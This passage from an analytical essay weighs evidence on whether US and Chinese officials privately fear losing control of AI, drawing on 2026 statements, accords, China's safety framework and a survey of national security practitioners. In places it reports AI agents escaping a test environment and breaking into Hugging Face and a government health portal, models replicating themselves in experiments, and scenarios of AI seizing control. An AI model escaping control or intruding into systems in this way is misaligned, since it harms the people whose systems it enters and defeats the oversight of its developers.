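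Outsiders may also have less information in future. IBTimes UK reported that the government had recently told its own body for vetting these models to stop publishing reports. If that instruction still holds, the lack of a published warning is almost no evidence about what the body has found.

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told a technology conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He said he was describing conversations with the president's other security and economic advisers. If so, his remark is more evidence of what senior officials say in private, though AFP interpreted the speech as a tacit defence of the administration's recent hard line.

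After comparing AI to nuclear weapons, CIA director Ratcliffe talked about rivals who wanted to steal and manipulate American technology, and about a "sword" and a "shield" for cyber operations. The fear he expressed was therefore of AI's power in the wrong hands, although someone worried about losing control of AI might use the same comparison, since a nuclear weapon can go off by accident. He also openly claimed to watch AI closely, saying that tracking new technologies had been his highest priority, "right up there with China", since he took office 18 months earlier.

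Some legislators also wanted the Pentagon to monitor rivals' progress towards AGI. A draft amendment from June, posted on a U.S. House of Representatives website, would have created a "dedicated analytical cell" to track China and other adversaries. The cell's legal mandate would have been public, but its staff could have fulfilled it without considering whether anyone could control AGI.

### One Thursday in September

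By September many more people were talking about loss of control. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post got more than 150 million views within days.

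On Thursday 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that America would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI". Trump didn't limit his answer about extinction to the present, as Obama had in 2016 when he told his staff not to worry about machines taking over yet.

The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, he called Coxon's post "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could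 deal with potential harms.

Michael had reasons to dismiss the warning. He had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, and he wanted to use AI software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He would have had trouble asking for that while saying that such software might kill everyone. He may also have been sincere. Either way, he had heard the warning and publicly rejected it, much as JASON had nine years earlier. But by 2026 he could no longer say that nobody had built machines with general abilities.

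*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz of the New York Times, reports that officials at another Washington conference praised AI in nearly every panel and hardly discussed slowing down. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, talked about keeping the technology from "people who would do us harm", but not about agents escaping control. Lawmakers and aides said that until that week many members of Congress had cared about AI mostly because voters disliked data centres.

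Sanger and Volz compared this with the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government must act on even a 1% chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had just put the risk of mass extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Anyone who applied Cheney's rule and believed Hubinger would be doing a great deal. The most likely explanation for Washington's inaction is that few officials believed him, and many computer scientists didn't either.

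But former officials told the reporters that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration wanted to do more about AI's safety risks and were afraid to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who had left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, called it "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives who heard about a possible new policy sometimes phoned Trump to complain, and that the policy might then be changed or dropped.

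This is among the best evidence of private concern in Washington that year. Officials apparently kept quiet to protect their careers and influence, and nobody had organised any concealment. It is less clear what worried them. Garcia's examples concerned national security policy in general, so some of his former colleagues may have been thinking more of hackers and pathogens than of machines that resist correction. An official's silence after 10 September is even weaker evidence of her views than it was before, because the president had told everyone what he wanted to hear.

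Coxon's post alarmed members of both parties enough that they proposed investigating the AI companies. This suggests that the intelligence agencies had not already been warning many of them about loss of control in closed briefings, since a private citizen's social media post should then have surprised them less. However, the agencies may have briefed only a handful of members.

### The accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after saying he had no concerns, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, board oversight, and audits by people inside and outside the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make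 the terms binding.

The name "Super Intelligence Force" is misleading. Trump had been pushing to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and in official American documents after that, the term often just means AI. Future searches of the archives for "superintelligence" will therefore show a sudden increase in late 2026, but much of that material will be about fraud and export licences.

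The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company had until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and would aim to have an independent board committee review whether it was keeping to the accord.

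The White House also publicly set the end of December as the deadline for the companies to announce how they would monitor the alignment of their models, to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had already done this to Hugging Face. When AI systems act against their makers' wishes in this way, it counts as loss of control in the broad sense, which covers failures of present systems. The White House's wording is far more concrete than anything in the March assessment.

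Washington's response is still modest evidence that officials believed in AI risk. The companies had embarrassing incidents to answer for, and the government needed to respond visibly without slowing them down. The response set no penalty for missing a deadline. Officials who thought a catastrophe was likely would probably have wanted the power to stop a training run.

At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Somebody in the government must have studied the question, but the statement doesn't include the analysis. This suggests that there is further unpublished work on AI, though the NSA would obviously be working in this field anyway.

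### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, who had replaced Gabbard as director of national intelligence in August, was to lead it. He is a corporate lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is not an AI researcher. The other leaders were the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had dismissed Coxon's warning three weeks earlier.

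Clayton explained putting the intelligence director in charge in terms of the race, though the choice might look like a sign of hidden alarm. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reprinted. He added that coming second would increase the "identified, and unidentified, risks", above all from America's adversaries.

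According to the Journal, the Force's charter requires its members to review how agencies hear about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend ways to improve the response under the government's existing powers. They also have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

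The first meeting took place on 15 October. Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times reported that the Force planned how to carry out the accord, set up committees, and asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. It also arranged for the Department of Labor to report regularly on AI and jobs. In a television interview the next day, Clayton talked about espionage and said that AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks. Espionage was an obvious subject, because two days before the meeting prosecutors had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in the company's offices. But this was Clayton's first big interview after the meeting, and he apparently did not want to talk about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

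The Justice Department then set up a task force to work with Clayton's. It wrote the founding memorandum on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the memorandum, which is about misuse by foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters. Prosecutors need a person or a company to charge, so this focus is natural and is weak evidence of what they think about loss of control.

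By early December the Force had ordered studies and set deadlines. It had included loss of control in the accord, but Clayton's public remarks were mostly about staying ahead of China and other rivals. The United States and China had agreed in September to begin a dialogue on the subject, so the American position may also depend partly on what Beijing says.

### Do the spy agencies see only old threats?

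On 14 September, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) argued in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that people should listen to the intelligence agencies instead of the companies. He thinks everyone else in the debate has something to gain. In his view, warnings of extinction bring the companies attention and make AI a national security matter that the public mustn't interfere with. He adds that researchers who ridicule those warnings often favour freely downloadable models, which strict rules would hurt. He wrote that the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he mostly agrees.

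He relies mainly on the March assessment. He quotes the remarks about control and autonomy and a line saying that AI and quantum computing will matter for national security, and calls this the "sum total" of what 18 agencies said about the dangers of AI. He adds that the Department of Homeland Security lists familiar problems such as disinformation, cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons, and that RAND, in its assessment for the same department, treated AI as adding chaos to existing problems.

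Sorting the main official acts and statements of 2026 by the danger they concerned gives him a good deal of support.

| Date | Act or statement | How the public learned of it | Danger it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Threat assessment | Official publication | Mostly power, with two vague remarks on control |
| 2 June | Voluntary review of new models | Official publication | Mostly misuse |
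| Before 11 June | Rudd's briefing to Warner | Warner repeated it | Power and misuse |
| 12 June | Export control on two models | Anthropic withdrew them | Misuse by foreigners |
| 30 June | Ratcliffe's nuclear comparison | Speech | Power and misuse |
| 10 September | Trump on extinction | Answer to a reporter | Power; he denied any fear of extinction |
| 10 September | Michael on Coxon's warning | Speech | None; he rejected the warning |
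| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Trump's own post | Mostly power |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force | Official publication | Misuse |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | White House statement | Partly loss of control in present systems |

Klippenstein's reading of the March assessment is less well supported. The two remarks on control and autonomy are hard to describe as old threats made bigger, since no earlier machine raised this kind of worry about its autonomy. He also leaves out a passage in which the agencies say that AI and quantum technology "open up new risks" that require serious analysis "from the outset". The agencies may have meant only new kinds of hacking, but they described the risks as new, not as larger versions of old ones. The passage also shows that his three quotations don't cover everything in the assessment about AI risk.

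The assessment is also a poor place to look for concern about extinction. It covers threats "primarily during the next year", so an agency that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 might reasonably leave it out. It uses information up to 14 March, before Mythos appeared and months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Homeland Security document that Klippenstein calls the most recent is from September 2024. Both documents are weak evidence of what the agencies thought when he was writing.

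An unclassified document can't show what the classified version contains, and in the assessment's foreword the agencies offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting". They also leave out things they plainly know. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that they understated cyber threats. ThreatCluster's *2026 Intelligence Assessment Highlights Cyber Threats from Adversaries*, an automated summary of that criticism, notes that they did not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone companies. American agencies had been warning about both in public for years. If the agencies could leave out two campaigns they had already publicized, the fact that the assessment doesn't mention extinction doesn't show that nobody in the agencies fears it.

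Klippenstein only touches on a better argument. He concedes that the agencies often exaggerate threats. An agency that wanted money and powers would gain from hinting at a machine uprising, so its restraint is some evidence that its leaders don't believe in one. The argument is weaker because the agencies answer to a president who finds the idea silly.

Rudd's briefing is still the best glimpse of what officials say in private. It was far more alarming than anything in the March assessment, and it concerned hacking, which fits Klippenstein's view. But Rudd's agency defends those classified networks, so he would have briefed Warner about hacking whatever his colleagues thought about losing control of AI.

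## What Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI

Outsiders mostly have to rely on texts that the Communist Party has chosen to publish. China has no legislator who, like Mark Warner, can repeat a secret briefing at an open hearing without fear of prosecution. Its retired officials seldom give long interviews like Ben Buchanan's about what the leadership expected.

Those texts mention human control of AI surprisingly often. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, so that AI did not become a runaway horse. That October Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used nearly the same words with President Trump in 2026. It is hard to work out what Chinese officials mean by these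 words.

### A lesson for the Politburo

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a "collective study session" on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Party. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, describes these sessions as monthly meetings on the big questions that worry senior officials. An expert usually lectures first, and then Xi gives a speech. The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an Jiaotong University. The Politburo had held one earlier session on AI, in 2018.

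DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the session by specialists, notes that the fullest public account is a report by the state news agency, Xinhua. The report doesn't include what Zheng said about risk or what the members asked him.

The session was mainly about getting ahead in AI. According to Xinhua's report, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stressed the importance of superiority in AI, asked for better Chinese chips and software, and wanted scientists to use AI to speed up their research. He also said that AI brought risks the country had never faced before, and called for new laws and for ways to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI stayed "safe, reliable and controllable".

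### One word for safety and security

Party speeches rely on set phrases, which drafters choose carefully and lower officials copy. Copying them shows obedience and helps a ministry justify its budget. A phrase that moves from a leader's speech into a plan and then into a law becomes something like an instruction. In April 2025 Xi asked for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines for AI. Six months later the Central Committee repeated that list in its proposals for the next five-year plan. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for officials to monitor and assess AI's risks.

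When offices repeat the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", it shows that the subject has priority, but not that every office has thought about it, so the repetitions aren't independent evidence. The phrase can't have begun as a reaction to recent models, because Xinhua used it in its account of the 2018 session, four years before ChatGPT.

Key Chinese terms are also ambiguous in translation. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety" plan may be about hackers. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that no foreign supplier can cut the country off, but it can also mean control of what people read. Rules from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for developers to check, beginning with content that violates those values. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore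 be worried about AI that resists correction, reliance on American chips, or chatbots that discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Censorship probably doesn't fully explain Xi's talk of unprecedented risks from AI. In November 2025 he led another study session, on internet content. According to CSET's commentary in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, he seemed to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the Chinese internet.

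A call for human control of AI may not be about the risk of losing control of it. In October 2026, a commentary by China Economic Net, a state outlet, called for AI that is "controlled by people" and serves them, but the risks it named at the outset were disinformation, leaks of personal data, entrenched bias and malicious use. A better sign that leaders are aware of loss of control is a specific description of an AI acting against its makers, such as copying itself to avoid being switched off.

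### Brakes and circuit breakers

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, gave the best-known Chinese warning about AI at Davos on 21 January 2025, while answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that he compared AI to a car on a fast road and said that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator". He also hoped AI would be Ali Baba's cave and not a Pandora's box of uncontrollable risks.

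The driver in Ding's comparison wants to go fast, though people often quote it as a sign of alarm. Buchanan used railway brakes to make the same point for the Biden administration. Ding had also told Schwab that AI brings revolutionary change, not gradual progress, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), but that remark was about AI's power. Still, a senior leader had volunteered the idea of uncontrollable risk to a foreign audience, and he probably knew roughly what Schwab would ask.

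A month later the authorities published a new national emergency plan, which replaced one from 2006. Most of it concerns disasters such as floods, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, but it also lists AI safety as a subject that needs attention. The planners didn't explain what an AI emergency would be, so both a cyberattack that used AI and a system that nobody could stop would fit. The plan is good evidence that officials expect AI to cause serious trouble, but it gives little indication of what kind.

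The AI Safety Governance Framework is much more specific. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which also runs internet censorship. Even that version raised the possibility that AI would one day gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans.

In September 2025 the committee published version 2.0, which makes preventing loss of control one of its basic principles. Version 2.0 describes loss-of-control risks that could threaten human survival, and says people should keep the final decision. It suggests "circuit breakers" and a way to take control of a system with a single command. It also proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

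The drafters plainly knew the argument that people worried about AI make, so this can't be a concern about censorship or foreign chips misread as one about losing control. Their mention of self-awareness, which the argument doesn't need, suggests that they mixed in some science fiction. A Chinese state body has therefore openly shown awareness of the risk, at least on paper, in stronger terms than the American intelligence agencies used in March 2026.

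But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Loss of control is also just one of many risks it lists, along with bias, privacy and unemployment, and a committee told to list every risk will include this one whether or not its members worry about it. The framework also doesn't show that Xi has read the passage.

China could go further if its leaders wanted to. Companies already have to register chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public, which gives the state a legal way to delay a release that Britain lacks. China has used this power mainly to check content. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its leaders probably would not have set these targets if they expected to lose control of such agents soon.

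### Who does the research

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association is a network of existing bodies and has no known budget comparable to the £66 million a year of Britain's institute. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that its early work was mostly representing China in talks abroad. Chinese tests of dangerous models are more likely to come from its members than from the association itself.

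Some of those tests concern loss of control directly. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported testing leading models for risks including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. No model crossed the laboratory's red lines. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, had reported that two freely downloadable models could make working copies of themselves. The team gave the models software that let them run commands on a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten.

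The Fudan result is less frightening than it sounds because the models were following instructions, on a machine they already had access to, and nobody tried to stop them. Anyone could download their weights, so they also didn't need to steal them from a company's servers. Still, researchers at a Chinese state university were able to study this danger openly and publish their findings.

The most detailed surveys of Chinese AI safety work come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes such work. Its 2025 survey found that Chinese groups were publishing more than twice as many papers on the safety of frontier models as a year earlier. Concordia has an interest in presenting a hopeful picture, but outsiders can look up the papers. In July 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against AI risk, graded seven developers on safety and gave an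 F to the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu. No American firm scored above a C+, and the Chinese grades may partly reflect that Chinese firms publish less about their safety practices.

### The talks with Washington

China and the United States agreed to hold official talks on AI after Xi met President Biden near San Francisco in 2023. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and its global governance. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed in principle to resume the talks.

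Chinese and US trade negotiators then took up AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariffs were also on the agenda in that round.

Xi, who was at the White House that day, spoke of a shared duty to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

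The governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but did not adopt the term. Nothing suggests that either side took "super intelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability.

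It is unclear how much of this exists yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told Chinese television in early October that, as far as he knew, the incident channel was already running, but in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still talking about establishing it. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report of Bessent's speech, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

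Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that uses AI. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Nine days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

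This covers only what people choose to delegate, like the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both thought minimal guardrails were good but "didn't get into definitions".

### Worry or diplomacy

Chinese leaders may talk about human control because they fear losing it, or because the subject is useful in diplomacy. The evidence that the fear is real comes mostly from what officials tell each other and Chinese companies. The framework is addressed largely to Chinese developers. In May 2023 the Central National Security Commission, a secretive Party body that Xi chairs, called for better governance of AI *anquan*. An official guide to the Party's 2024 reform plan told readers to abandon growth that sacrifices safety. Xi also kept raising human control with a president who had just said he had no fear of extinction and who,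 in Shenzhen, rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, so it was not an obvious way to please him.

The diplomatic reading has good evidence too. A shared danger is a good reason to ask a rival for cooperation, and it is easy to mention. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". He was almost certainly thinking of American restrictions on chips. Washington had tightened those restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets Xi's unusual warmth there as an attempt to stop the dispute from getting worse.

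China also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this to reporters three days after Xi's September visit ended, according to Xinhua. A central role for the UN would give more say to the many developing countries whose support China seeks. Even the framework had a foreign audience, since the committee published it in English and presented it as a way to carry out Xi's global initiative.

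State television mixed the two motives in a single October programme. Viewers heard Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who helped to invent modern AI, say that no country wants AI to take over. They also learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health portal. The idea of machines taking over is clearly not taboo in China, but the examples were American, and the presenters described the anxiety as hanging over American society.

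Most likely, some Chinese officials and scientists do take loss of control seriously, and the leadership counts it as one risk among many, below the risk of falling behind America. Diplomats then raise the worry because it is both respectable and convenient. The speeches to Trump do little to show which reading is right, since Xi would probably have made them either way. A sacrifice at home would be much stronger evidence, for example if regulators delayed a leading Chinese model because it had deceived its testers.

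### Which traces would show in China

Many of the traces described earlier are harder to detect in China. A leaker there faces a long prison sentence and has no free newspaper to take the documents to, so a secret would probably last longer than Grimes's American cases suggest. If a programme had a 60% chance of leaving no public trace in ten years, finding no trace after that time would lower a 5% estimate only to about 3%. In the earlier example, where that chance was 20%, the estimate fell to 1%.

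Chips remain among the better clues. Washington licenses Nvidia's sales to China, and analysts can estimate how many more chips are smuggled in. But Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own. Foreign sales figures will become less informative if China succeeds.

Satellites can photograph a Chinese data centre as easily as an American one, but the images don't show who is using it, and its electricity use wouldn't stand out in national figures. Running 100,000 H100s takes 130 megawatts, which is about 0.03% of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

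In 2021 CSET researchers published a study of 343 contracts for AI equipment found in the Chinese military's public purchasing records. They couldn't see classified purchases, which a hidden AGI programme would presumably involve.

American newspapers reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists from visiting the United States. The authorities may have wanted to protect a secret programme, but they may also have feared that these people would be arrested, be hired away or talk too freely about ordinary company work. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others went on publishing papers and model weights, which is modest evidence that no secret programme had absorbed the country's best people. The American commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI also gave little evidence that China had one.

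A group monitoring AI risk in secret would be nearly invisible to outsiders, and in China it would hardly be unusual. Xinhua's journalists have long written confidential bulletins for officials alongside the news they publish, and ministries and universities also send leaders secret reports. Some of these bulletins and reports have probably discussed losing control of AI, but outsiders can't tell how many, or whether Xi found them convincing.

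## What officials, legislators and executives say when asked

Officials who worry in private leave little trace in speeches and published papers. To find them, researchers and campaigners have since 2023 questioned American security officials, British and American legislators, and chief executives, either with a promise of anonymity or without reporters present. Many of the questioners campaign about AI risk or take money from those who do, so it matters a good deal whom they asked and how.

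### Who answered the practitioner survey

The most thorough attempt to ask policymakers came from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that had described them as treating loss of control almost as science fiction. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 national security practitioners answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute wanted to know how policymakers weigh the danger of losing control of AI against its benefits. Its inspiration was the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to decide whether the odds of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere were low enough to go ahead.

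Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. About a fifth of those with government experience, roughly 20 people, had worked for an intelligence agency. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the researchers, said at the launch that many respondents were still in government and that her organisation had previously found such people very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the published results don't separate serving officials from former ones. A retired general is free to talk about AI publicly, so a worry he reports anonymously isn't necessarily one he has kept secret.

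The institute recruited respondents through its professional contacts and then through those contacts' suggestions. It sent 350 invitations and paid $150 for each completed survey. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where they may have been more careful about how they sounded. About 93% of all respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. The results therefore describe AI specialists within the security world, and an average colonel or diplomat might answer very differently.

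The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The Institute for Security and Technology's policy is that supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions. Bias is more likely to have come from who chose to reply. The project's web page, *AI Risk Barometer*, names the Future of Life Institute and mentions "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario". People who thought the subject silly would have had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the survey.

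The response rate limits how much nonresponse could have skewed the result. 87% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. If all 111 answered that question, and all 239 people who didn't complete the survey would have given a lower figure, about 28% of everyone invited would still have said 10% or more. That is a minimum for the institute's own contacts, who were hardly a random selection either, but it is far too high for the worry to be confined to a few eccentrics.

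### What they think about losing control

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Full sample | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | Full sample | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Full sample | Most said under 1% |
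| Is the risk of catastrophe above your own limit? (calculated from two answers) | The 56 who gave a figure for both | 45% above, 16% in the same range, 39% below |
| Could operators regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace? | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | None highly confident; 48% said it depends on implementation |
| Best way to regulate AI's cyber risks | The same 42 | 93% chose some kind of standard |

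A median of 33% is surprising, because nothing American agencies published in 2026 suggested odds like that. A quarter of respondents said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more, which suggests that they disagreed about what the question meant as well as about the future.

The answers about deaths support this. Although the median respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only 40% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more, and most thought extinction very unlikely. Many must therefore think AI could get out of control without killing millions of people. They may have been thinking of something like a hacking agent that its operators can't find and shut down. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the question as being about AI beyond human control "with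 no way to regain it", but the full report describes it without those words. That phrase makes a big difference, as with the official definitions compared earlier.

AI researchers seem more worried than security officials about the worst case. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. The questions differed, since Grace's included loss of power, but the answers give no sign that security officials privately know of a reason to be more afraid.

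People promoting the survey made the results sound stronger than they were. The press release said that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control, when 33% was the median probability they gave. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead researcher, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median of 33% doesn't support. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was more accurate.

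Even with anonymity, respondents put misuse first. When ranking the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Only 39% included people gradually giving up their decisions to AI systems, the item closest to loss of control. One respondent feared that officials would lose track of what they had handed over to AI while their own skills declined. That could leave people unable to correct a system even if it didn't resist them.

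These priorities match what agency heads said publicly in 2026, which is evidence that officials who talk about hackers in public don't privately fear AI itself more. But the survey closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers.

### How much risk they would accept

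In the most quoted result, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Journalists and campaigners can easily make this sound as if most security officials said the work should stop.

About half the sample, 56 people, gave a number for both the risk and their limit, and the 61% is 34 of those 56. Nine of the 34 put both answers in the same range, such as 1% to 5%, so they might think the risk is slightly below their limit. Only 25 people, or 45% of the 56, clearly put the risk above their limit. According to a heading in the report's appendix, "most" did, but 45% is less than half.

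Respondents also set different limits. The largest group, 35%, would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name a figure. People who count as over their limit can therefore have very different estimates of the risk. For example, one might accept 0.5% and expect 2%, while another might accept 5% and expect 50%.

Even by the smaller count, twenty-five people with national security experience, most of whom probably work on AI policy, think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should. In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, and Philip Reiner, the think tank's head, describe a gap between the community's judgement and what its institutions do, and call it "the finding underneath all other findings". Ezra Klein complained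 to Ben Buchanan about the same gap in the Biden White House. Because of this gap, inaction is a poor guide to what individual officials believe.

### Do they want regulation?

The Institute for Security and Technology claims in its press release that anonymous respondents strongly agreed that mandatory regulation is necessary, but that this agreement "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". If so, this would be a clear case of private concern.

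The 93% in favour of regulation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It represents about 39 of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section. The researchers asked them which approach to AI's cyber risks would be most effective, which encourages people to pick one. Only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements for every sector, while 31% preferred standards for particular sectors and 36% wanted a mixture of the two. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported this as a split over how to regulate, which seems fairer. The question was also about cyberattacks, so a person could answer it without having thought about an AI that resists correction.

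Results from the whole sample were more modest. Asked to balance speed against safety in AI development, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed, and 38% chose a balanced approach.

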